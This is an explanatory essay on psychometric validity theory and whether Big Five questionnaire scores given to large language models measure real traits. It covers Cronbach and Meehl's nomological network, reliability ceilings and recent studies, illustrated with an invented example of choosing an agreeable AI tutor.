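# Validity theory and the personality scores of language models

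## Personality scores of language models and the question of validity

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that builds tests and studies what can be inferred from their scores. Many of its personality tests are questionnaires in which a person rates statements such as "I sympathize with others' feelings", and a psychologist turns the ratings into numbers for a few broad traits. The most common scheme, the Big Five, consists of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. A model's trait score is a number for a personality trait, computed from its answers to the questionnaire's statements, or items.

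Researchers disagree about whether such scores are valid. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models with the IPIP-NEO, an open-source Big Five inventory of 300 items, and concluded that some models yield reliable and valid scores under specific prompts. Nature Machine Intelligence later published the work as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item IPIP-NEO and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The disagreement comes partly from the word "valid". In the loosest sense, a test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, but psychologists have never agreed on what that requires.

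### How a trait score is made

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) to 25 models in March 2026, using a typical procedure. In a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text, he asked the model to rate how well a personality statement described it, as a whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and told it that no answer was correct or incorrect. The user message then contained a single item, which began "I see myself as someone who". He presented each item in a new conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

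A model's answer to the same item can vary, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws range. Contreras set it to 1.0, asked each item 30 times and averaged the answers. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) justifies the same setting on the grounds that models answer their users at temperature 1.0, so the scores describe the system as people use it. Sampling at this temperature adds noise, which lowers every correlation a researcher later computes.

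Serapio-García and colleagues avoided sampling noise by taking the most probable of the permitted answers. This can give a different score from averaging repeated samples. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the answer 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.6 to 5, repeated sampling gives an average near 4.5, while the most probable answer is 5.

Most questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, where agreeing counts against the trait. On a five-point scale the scorer subtracts the answer to such an item from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) prints a ten-item agreeableness scale with four reverse-keyed items. The table shows the scoring for a set of invented answers to it.

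| Item | Keying | Mean answer over 30 runs | Scored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am interested in people | forward | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Sympathize with others' feelings | forward | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Have a soft heart | forward | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Take time out for others | forward | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Feel others' emotions | forward | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Make people feel at ease | forward | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Feel little concern for others | reverse | 1.4 | 4.6 |
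| Insult people | reverse | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Am not interested in other people's problems | reverse | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Am not really interested in others | reverse | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The scored values add up to 44.0, and their average, 4.4, is the trait score.

Reverse-keyed items guard against a respondent that leans toward one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

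$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (here 3), $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias toward high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. After scoring, the forward-keyed items average $\theta_i + b_i$ and the reverse-keyed ones $\theta_i - b_i$. With equal numbers of each, the bias cancels. With six against four, a fifth of it stays in the score. A model that answered 4 to everything would score 4.0 on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items, 3.2 on the ten items above and 3.0 on a balanced set.

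Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item. Across all 56, they attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. In the invented answers above, the forward-keyed items average 4.42 and the reverse-keyed ones 4.38 after scoring, so leaning toward high numbers cannot explain the score of 4.4. A habit of choosing the socially approved answer still could, because it pushes answers to both kinds of item toward agreeableness.

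### The agreeable tutor

Suppose the answers in the table come from a chat assistant whose developer wants to call it "agreeable" and therefore choose it for a tutoring service. The example is invented and recurs throughout.

An agreeableness score does not by itself show that the questionnaire measures anything in the assistant, since a program that picked its answers at random would also receive one, of about 3. If the questionnaire does measure something, a score of 4.4 might reflect considerate treatment of users, or only a learned pattern of how considerate people fill in questionnaires. Psychologists would also compare a human test-taker's score with the scores of a norm group, and it is far from obvious which group to use for a chat assistant.

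The developer must also consider what the score allows them to infer. The ten ratings are about soft hearts and other people's problems, but the service needs to know how the assistant will treat a pupil who has got the same fraction wrong five times. The last question is what the developer may do with the score. Even if the assistant is agreeable with pupils, that may be a reason not to choose it, because a tutor that avoids conflict may let mistakes stand. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with users at the expense of accuracy, and measures four facets of agreeableness (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy) because of their theoretical link to it.

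A construct is a postulated attribute, such as agreeableness, that a test is said to measure but that nobody observes directly. The attribute is the property itself, which the test-taker may or may not have. Psychologists can postulate a construct of agreeableness for chat assistants without showing that any assistant has the attribute.

### Model, persona or set of outputs

A personality score describes a respondent, and a language model's score could describe at least three. One is the trained model, the fixed set of numerical parameters produced by training. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the countless people whose writing they were trained on. If the score describes the trained model, the assistant's 4.4 estimates a lasting feature of that model and ought to remain stable. *Personality testing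 of large language models* (2024) accordingly adopts a definition of human personality as a relatively stable and enduring internal characteristic, and examines whether models' answers hold steady over time.

The respondent may instead be a persona, a character that a model presents by default or because a prompt asks for it. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* describes 275 characters in 50 to 100 words each and has a model rate how accurately each of 40 statements fits the character. The resulting agreeableness scores describe the characters, not the model. Often it is harder to tell which of the two a score describes. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that a simple role-playing prompt, typically one sentence long, raised the openness score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 3.40 to 4.80. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) includes a version of its prompt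 with the line "Answer as if you were a person", because some models otherwise replied that an AI cannot make such assessments. Adding the line gets these models to answer, but makes it unclear whether the answers belong to the model or to a persona.

The most cautious interpretation is that the score describes only a set of outputs. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, defining a construct, for language models, as a systematic pattern of responses, without any claim about an underlying psychological state. On this reading, the assistant's 4.4 summarizes 300 answers to ten items under one prompt. That is hard to dispute, but it is of little use to the developer, because the tutoring service will run under a different prompt and may bring out a different persona.

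The choice of respondent also affects the statistics. To get enough variation, Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies, five instructions and five versions of the rating scale into 1,250 simulated response profiles for each model, then computed correlations across those profiles. Meyer and colleagues computed theirs across 56 models. The first analysis shows how answers vary together when the prompt changes, and the second shows how models differ from one another, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues more generally that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. The right choice of respondent depends partly on what a language model is, and theories disagree about that.

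### Reliability and its limits

Reliability is how consistent scores are across occasions, wordings and items. Lin distinguishes test-retest reliability (the same test repeated on another occasion), parallel-forms reliability (differently worded prompts with the same meaning) and internal consistency (several items measuring one construct). All three are hard to achieve with language models, because small changes to a prompt can shift their answers and some models agree with contradictory items.

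The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form it depends only on the number of items, $k$, and the average correlation between pairs of items, $\bar r$, after reverse-keyed items have their scores turned round:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.30 give an alpha of 0.81. Sixty such items, the number the IPIP-NEO uses for each trait, give 0.96, even though the individual items are no better. Alpha is calculated from correlations across respondents, so it cannot be calculated for one assistant with a single score. The developer would need a group of respondents, and must again decide whether the group consists of models or prompted personas.

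High internal consistency does not show that the items measure the intended construct. Anything that makes the answers rise and fall together will raise alpha, and a bias toward high numbers has this effect on any questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items, as Meyer and colleagues point out.

Low reliability, on the other hand, does limit what a test can show. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a stable part plus random error, and defines reliability as the stable part's share of the variance. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation one observes between them is

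$$r_{XY} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the stable parts and $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the two reliabilities. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the square root sets a ceiling. Say the developer scores thirty candidate assistants on agreeableness with a reliability of 0.40. Even if agreeableness settled completely how patient an assistant is with pupils, and the developer could measure patience without error, the two would correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63.

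Contreras applied this ceiling in a study of 25 models, which answered the BFI and 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across traits, which capped the possible correlations at 0.55 to 0.78. The questionnaire scales had alphas of 0.93 or more, yet their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. Only verbosity came near its ceiling, with a correlation of 0.40. The sample was small, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, so modest correlations for single traits remain possible. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high alpha as a sign that a score predicts behaviour.

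Researchers therefore look at correlations with other measures. Correlations with measures of related constructs are convergent evidence, and the absence of correlations with measures of unrelated constructs is discriminant evidence. Serapio-García and colleagues, for instance, checked whether IPIP-NEO agreeableness correlated strongly with BFI agreeableness and much less with BFI extraversion, and required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. But both questionnaires ask for self-ratings on a five-point scale, so a response bias common to both could be mistaken for agreement about a trait.

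### Validation before 1955

Until the middle of the twentieth century, testers mostly validated a test against a criterion, an outcome they cared about and could record. As Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the tester gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. An employer can use a block-moving test to hire workers without caring about blocks, as long as the score predicts something the employer does care about. The psychologist Anne Anastasi held that a test could be validated only against a specifically defined criterion, and that any claim beyond this was "pure speculation". The alternative was content validity, for which the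 tester defines a universe of tasks and systematically draws the items from it. This suits a spelling test, because the tester cares about the words themselves.

Validating a test against a criterion requires a criterion at least as trustworthy as the test, and validating it by content sampling requires people to accept some universe of behaviour as the definition of the trait. Personality testing rarely has either. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a tester who wants to know whether counting dots in a patient's copy of a drawing reveals "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist turns out to have called one easygoing patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, and there is no reason to think this is a better sign of rigidity than the dots. Validating the psychiatrist's ratings would require another criterion, which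 would itself need validating, and so on. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this regress.

The developer of the tutoring service is in the same position. If the developer claimed only that questionnaire scores predict pupils' ratings of their lessons, a correlation across enough assistants would be sufficient evidence, and the word "agreeable" could be dropped. But calling an assistant agreeable means more than that. No rating of transcripts is an unquestioned standard of agreeableness in a chat assistant, and there is no accepted list of the behaviours that make it up. For such cases, a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 added construct validity as a further category. Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part, explained its logic in 1955.

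Four accounts of validity have competed since then. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that links it to other constructs and to observations, and that validating a test means testing this network. In Samuel Messick's unified account, validity is a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of scores. Michael Kane requires test users to write out an interpretation/use argument, which contains each inference and assumption that leads from the answers to a claim or decision, and to check each one. In the causal account of Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

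## Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from statements that a person who has the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a stated probability. A developer who calls the chat assistant agreeable accepts a few such statements about the questionnaire and many about other situations. In their 1955 paper, Cronbach and Meehl ask testers to write these statements down as laws and compare them with data.

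### The six principles

The word "nomological" comes from the Greek for law. In paraphrase, the principles are these:

1. To say scientifically what something is, one states the laws in which it occurs. A nomological network is the interlocking system of laws that makes up a theory.
2. The laws may link observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to each other. They may be statistical or deterministic.
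3. A construct is admissible only if it occurs in a network in which at least some laws involve observables.
4. Scientists learn more about a construct by extending its network or by making parts of the network more definite.
5. Adding a construct or a relation is justified if it yields laws that observation confirms, or if fewer laws then predict the same observations. When observations do not fit, scientists have some freedom in choosing where to change the network.
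6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if their positions in the network tie them to the same construct.

The table gives invented laws of each kind for the tutoring service.

| Kind of law | Example |
|---|---|
| Between observables | Assistants with higher questionnaire scores more often tell pupils that a wrong answer is right. |
| From construct to observable | The more agreeable an assistant is, the higher it scores on the questionnaire. |
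| Between constructs | More agreeable assistants are more sycophantic. |

The developer can directly test only laws that relate observables to each other, so to test laws about constructs, the developer has to derive a law about observables from them. Suppose agreeableness correlates 0.8 with the questionnaire score and 0.5 with sycophancy, and sycophancy correlates 0.7 with how often an assistant approves wrong answers. If nothing else connects these variables, the questionnaire score should correlate 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 with how often an assistant approves wrong answers. The developer can look for that correlation among thirty candidate assistants.

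The admissibility rule allows constructs far from observation, as long as some derivation ends in a prediction about observable events. It excludes a hidden agreeableness that affects neither answers nor conduct. Cronbach and Meehl meant the rule to reassure readers who feared that construct validity would let testers claim anything. They write that testers cannot claim construct validation unless the network makes contact with observations and "exhibits explicit, public steps of inference".

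Cronbach and Meehl illustrate their sixth principle with temperature. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although no instrument measures both, because theory ties the two procedures to one quantity. By the same reasoning, a person and a language model can fill in the same questionnaire without it measuring the same thing in both, because what it measures depends on the laws the scores obey, not on the wording of the items.

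### Test X and anxiety

Cronbach and Meehl explain the procedure with an invented test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the correlation and a description of the study are sufficient. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations of the correlation matter. X might measure academic aspiration, for instance, in which case a threat to the students' finances should produce a different result.

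The paper then adds that Test X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire. Average scores on X are highest in patients with anxiety states, followed by patients with reactive depression, people diagnosed as normal, and psychopathic personalities. Sweating under the threat of failing psychology correlates 0.60 with sweating under the threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction is not peculiar to one exam. X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. Academic aspiration ought to be related to all three, so the tester can fairly safely reject the idea that X measures it.

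Cronbach and Meehl conclude that one can have "substantial confidence" that X measures anxiety proneness if the current theory of anxiety covers the variables that correlated with X and does not predict correlations where the tester found none. The null results count as evidence only because a theory implies where correlations should be missing. They also rule out only the rival explanation they were meant to test. If X is a questionnaire, students who readily admit to unpleasant feelings would score high on both X and the Taylor scale, so the correlation of 0.68 could reflect that readiness rather than anxiety. The sweating and the shock experiment distinguish the two better because neither relies on what students say about themselves.

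One alternative explanation for the tutor's agreeableness score is that the model has learned how considerate people fill in questionnaires. A second questionnaire would not distinguish this from agreeableness, so the developer needs a measure on which the two would differ, such as how the tutor treats a pupil who keeps making the same mistake.

The theory also determines how to interpret statistics that testers often present as favourable in themselves. High correlations among items support a test only if the theory of the trait predicts them. An intelligence test whose items correlated 0.95 with children's age would be suspect, because children of different ages should overlap in ability. Cronbach and Meehl treat stability over time in the same way. An agreeableness score of 4.4 that never changed would fit a trait of the trained model, but it would count against the interpretation that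 one particular prompt brings out an agreeable persona.

### Starting without a theory

Cronbach and Meehl set two requirements that are difficult to meet when testing a new kind of test-taker. A network around a construct must exist before a tester can validate the claim that a test measures it, and the test's users must accept substantially the same network. In their example, one person uses "aggressiveness" only for overt assault, while another also uses it for repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second person that a test measures aggressiveness persuades the first that it does not. Users who reject the theory of a test's author have to validate the test for themselves.

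Something similar could easily happen with the tutor. One researcher may expect agreeable assistants to go along with pupils' mistakes, as studies of sycophancy suggest, while another may count patient correction as part of being agreeable. If high scorers turn out to approve more wrong answers, the first will take this as evidence for the questionnaire and the second as evidence against it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends starting from a network that psychologists have already tested on people, so that words such as "reasoning" keep the meaning people give them. Freiesleben concedes that the network for models may turn out to be different. Lin reports that for language models the relations in such a network can appear, break down or reverse as the task changes.

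Cronbach and Meehl allow a construct to begin as just an inductive summary of behaviours that go together, without an elaborate theory. They imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests and finds that four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities) correlate, while the other three, which include reaction time, do not. The researcher reinterprets intelligence as the manipulation of words, which fits later reports that low scorers express themselves badly and misread complex directions. The verbal interpretation becomes doubtful when a test in which people arrange blocks, following instructions given in mime, turns out to belong to the same cluster.

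Even a construct this modest goes beyond the data, because it implies that untried tests with the same properties will behave like the known ones. Ye and colleagues' definition of a construct for language models is close to an inductive summary, and it also commits the developer to predictions. Calling a model's answers to ten items a pattern of agreeableness implies that it will answer an eleventh item in a similar way, and probably that it will reply agreeably to pupils.

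Findings can also be hard to summarise without theory. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire, has a "psychopathic deviate" scale that its developers derived from hospital patients with that diagnosis. Researchers later found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, pupils who dropped out of high school, and nurses whom supervisors described as unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short behavioural description that covers both the hunters and the actors. They say clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted all these results, but only by using several hypotheses about what lies behind the behaviour. Together, those hypotheses amount to a rough nomological network.

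People may also come to trust a measure more than the criterion they first used to judge it. The idea of temperature began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, but its expansion was related to how hot things felt, and different observers agreed on the readings. The instrument also made regularities clearer, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands. The human sense of temperature, once the criterion, became a minor and fallible indicator. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Intelligence testing had a similar history. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that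 the child was stupid, psychologists accepted the score and looked for whatever was distorting the child's achievement or the teachers' opinion.

Both histories began with agreement between the new measure and the old one, and Cronbach and Meehl say that psychologists would have discarded the Binet scale otherwise. A developer might hope that a personality questionnaire for chat assistants will overtake human judgment in the same way. But Contreras found almost no agreement between questionnaire scores and people's ratings of models' replies, though the ratings were unreliable.

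Later philosophers have asked how to tell progress from mere change when researchers keep revising a measure and its construct in light of each other. Stone (2021), in *Psychological Construct Validity*, counts a revision as progressive if it coheres with the epistemic goals of the research field. She uses a theory of explanatory coherence to constrain those goals, so that not every revision counts as progress.

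### When a prediction fails

Suppose the developer finds no correlation between questionnaire scores and the approval of wrong answers, although the laws above implied 0.28. Cronbach and Meehl offer three interpretations. The test may not measure the construct, in which case the questionnaire measures something other than agreeableness. The network that produced the prediction may be wrong, because agreeable assistants are not sycophantic or because sycophantic ones do not approve wrong answers. Or the study may have failed to test the prediction properly, because the developer counted approvals in a flawed way or tested too few assistants. With thirty assistants, a true correlation of 0.28 would reach statistical significance in only about a third of such studies. The result does not show which explanation is right.

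When a prediction fails, researchers should blame the test if many varied findings support the theory, and revise the theory if many support the test, as psychologists did with the child whose teachers complained. According to Cronbach and Meehl, most cases in psychology lie in between, and researchers have to guess where further research will be most productive. Freiesleben compares this to the Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science, which is that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false. For language models he would usually suspect the benchmark first, because the methods for building and checking benchmarks are still immature. He is discussing capability tests, but there is at least as much reason to suspect questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

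Because the network can be revised, anyone can protect a test by adding exceptions until the theory fits the results. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data whenever an investigator changes the theory, normally before the change is published. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* lists after-the-fact revision of the network among three common practices that allow testers to present virtually any measure as validated. The other two are treating constructs as conceptual placeholders and relying too much on generic statistical methods. The paper proposes judging a validity study by how much its result could shift confidence from rival interpretations to the proposed one.

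Cronbach and Meehl allow test users less freedom than researchers. For a practitioner, they write, "the burden of proof is on the test". A test's developer may keep investigating after a failure, but users have no justification for basing final decisions on the scores until the evidence is in. The developer of the tutoring service could therefore keep studying the questionnaire but could not yet justify using it to choose an assistant.

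### Stating a degree of validity

Cronbach and Meehl warn that rejecting the hypothesis of zero validity "does not finish the job". A tester should also estimate how valid the test is, ideally as the proportion of variance in the scores that is due to the construct. An exact figure is rarely possible, because no available measure corresponds closely enough to the construct, but the data may set limits on it.

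Their example is a test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory problems that require some creativity, which suggests a lower limit of 36 percent for the share due to creativity. That share then seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent.

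The lower limit is tentative because the laboratory problems might also draw on knowledge. If they too correlated 0.40 with the arithmetic test, one would have to remove the part of the overlap that knowledge explains:

$$\frac{(0.60 - 0.40 \times 0.40)^2}{1 - 0.40^2} \approx 0.23.$$

The range would widen to between 23 and 84 percent.

Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, wants psychologists to make such estimates routinely, using at least three independent methods for each construct. With two methods, a single correlation leaves too much open. If a questionnaire and human raters have nothing in common except the construct, the correlation between them is the product of each one's own correlation with the construct. A value of 0.40 could mean that the construct accounts for 40 percent of the variance in both, or for all of it in the ratings and 16 percent in the questionnaire.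 A third method settles the matter. Suppose that, across many assistants, the questionnaire correlates 0.40 with raters' judgments and 0.30 with a count of considerate acts, and that the judgments and the count correlate 0.48. The construct's share of the questionnaire's variance is then

$$\lambda_Q^2 = \frac{r_{QR}\,r_{QC}}{r_{RC}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.30}{0.48} = 0.25,$$

where $Q$, $R$ and $C$ stand for questionnaire, raters and count. Schimmack considers measures with less than 30 percent valid variance inadequate for personality assessment. He puts the usual figure for human rating scales at 30 to 50 percent, on limited evidence.

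The methods must be independent, as Schimmack shows with mothers', fathers' and teachers' ratings of whether children listen and whether they are organized. One rater's two ratings of a child correlated between 0.56 and 0.70. When two raters judged the same characteristic, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.56, hardly higher than when one rater judged listening and the other organization. After a statistical model removed the effects of individual raters, the two characteristics correlated at 0.99, so the ratings were not measuring two distinct things. Two self-report questionnaires for a language model are more like one rater's two ratings than like independent methods.

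Schimmack mainly complains that psychologists constantly cite the 1955 paper but seldom do what it recommends. Many articles offer reliability as the only evidence of validity, and users of popular scales do not know how valid those scales are. *Primacy of theory?* (2024) likewise notes that researchers who adopt construct validity do not always state the network. Schimmack's article grew out of his 2019 blog post, *Most published psychological measures are unvalid*. In a January 2025 note to that post, he wrote that most psychologists still ignore the problem.

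Schimmack's remedy is structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates relations among unobserved variables and between them and observed scores. He believes Cronbach and Meehl would have called their own proposal structural equation modelling if the method had existed. That is one reading of their paper, which also allows researchers to treat statistical factors as a convenient frame of reference and not as real dimensions of personality. Schimmack's distinction between nomological networks and the "network models" popular in psychology is more convincing. These models are diagrams of correlations among questionnaire items, and in their basic form they contain no unobserved variables, and so no constructs to validate.

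### Are there enough laws?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden doubt that the account can work even if researchers follow it. As Freiesleben quotes them, "Few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way." A physicist can pick out mass by the equations in which it occurs, but the laws of personality psychology are mostly modest correlations that many different attributes could fit. Borsboom and colleagues also object that a network can give meaning to a term for something that does not exist, such as phlogiston.

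Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychology "works with crude, half-explicit formulations" and that its incomplete networks leave the meaning of constructs underdetermined. On their account, psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is when they know all the laws about it. Until then, even a vague network gives the word whatever meaning it has. This answers the charge that psychologists are talking about nothing, but what a test of such a construct measures is vague too.

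Freiesleben replies that the weakness lies in the small networks psychologists have built. It is hard to test the same people on many constructs, but researchers can easily give a language model another hundred tasks, which would produce far more correlations. It is less clear whether this would produce laws, because the relations have to hold when the prompt or the model changes, and researchers have to predict them beforehand. Freiesleben's own example is reasoning, for which psychologists have a detailed theory of how human abilities are related.

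*Measuring the menu, not the food* argues that some laws connecting one questionnaire to another hold because of what the words mean. People who say they sympathize with others' feelings will usually also say that they feel others' emotions, and no psychological law is needed to explain why. *ALIGNS* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to construct nomological networks for human questionnaires, and cites a finding that the similarities language models compute between items correlate with people's survey answers. If the text of the items already contains so much of the network, a model trained on text may reproduce the human pattern of correlations just because it has learned how the words are related. Laws that connect a questionnaire to conduct, such as the treatment of a struggling pupil, are much less vulnerable to this problem.

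In *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, the methodologist Brian Haig calls the view of theories as networks of laws outmoded and proposes treating them as networks held together by explanation. He separates construct validation, which he understands as the evaluation of a theory, from test validation. He also recommends abductive methods, which reason from the evidence to the hypotheses that would explain it, alongside the usual practice of deriving predictions and checking them.

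Under Haig's approach, the tutor's developer would list possible explanations of the 4.4, such as a disposition to treat people considerately, a habit of giving socially approved answers, and training on text in which helpful characters describe themselves as kind. The developer would then compare how much of the evidence each explains, including the assistant's conduct with pupils. This is a more natural way to work when no one can state laws for chat assistants, and the tester in the anxiety example already does a simple version of it by rejecting academic aspiration as an explanation of the scores. But the quality of the comparison depends on which explanations are listed, and someone still has to explain how each would produce the ratings, which neither a questionnaire nor a table of correlations can do.

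## Testing the network on language models

Psychologists have a rough nomological network for the Big Five. Agreeable people tend to score low on questionnaires about aggression, extraverted people report more positive feelings, and two questionnaires for the same trait rank people in much the same order. Researchers who validate personality scores for language models usually treat these findings as predictions and check whether the models' scores fit them.

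Each prediction is a correlation across respondents, and how researchers obtain those respondents largely determines what the correlation means.

### Where the variation comes from

Asking one model the same questions repeatedly produces little useful variation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The models gave the same answer to most items every time. Any differences between repeated answers are sampling noise, which is unrelated from one item to the next.

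Some researchers therefore vary the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues put short biographies before each item, with lines such as "I work in an animal shelter", and Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas of the same kind. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics: Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models with Psychometric Validities*, picked a question at random, supplied a random answer to it, and had the model answer the remaining questions with all earlier answers in view. Other researchers count each model as one respondent. Contreras and Meyer and colleagues did this, as did Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*

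| Study | Respondents | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompts for each model | 18, including Flan-PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4o |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas for each model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 500 runs for each model, each with a random first answer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Contreras | 25 models | models from 17 developers, tested in 2026 |
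| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | 46 open-source models and 10 commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | 49 model families |

The studies that create respondents within one model all used models released in 2024 or earlier. Those that compare separate models are from 2026.

Suppose a director gives one actor 1,250 character sketches, and the actor fills in two personality questionnaires for each character. The two agreeableness scores will match closely, because the actor knows that a kind character would claim to sympathize with people on any questionnaire. The director can learn from the correlation how well the actor understands personality, but not how agreeable the actor is. Correlations across prompts given to one model have the same limitation. They can show that a model portrays personas coherently, but they may reflect only its ability to follow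 instructions.

Correlations across separate models are closer to what psychologists compute across people, but there are not many models to compare. To find the uncertainty in a correlation $r$ between $n$ independent respondents, statisticians convert it to

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

take 1.96 standard errors on either side, and convert back. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, $z$ is 0.549 and its standard error 0.243, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. The true relation could be negligible or very strong.

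Even this interval is too narrow, because models are not independent. Developers release the same design in several sizes and train on overlapping text. Meyer and colleagues count the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents, reasoning that they are distinct trained systems. If 20 models came from eight families whose members behaved identically, the interval would be the one for eight respondents, from −0.32 to 0.89. Contreras left out each developer in turn to check how much his results depended on any one of them. Most of the structure remained, but his verbosity scale changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The old and new versions of the scale had a similarity index of 0.61, where 1 means identical.

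Separate models may also differ too little for a questionnaire to distinguish them. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between their 244 models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in Big Five scores. When they compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants, the further training seemed to move scores toward socially desirable traits. If developers all train their assistants toward the same traits, even a questionnaire that distinguishes people well may show little difference between assistants. The tutoring service's thirty candidates, for example, might all score about 4.4.

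### Correlations across prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues report the best evidence that the human network also holds for language models. Each of their simulated respondents answered the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related constructs, 419 items in all. The table gives the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, and how far, on average, it exceeded the correlations between different traits.

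| Model | Same-trait correlation | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

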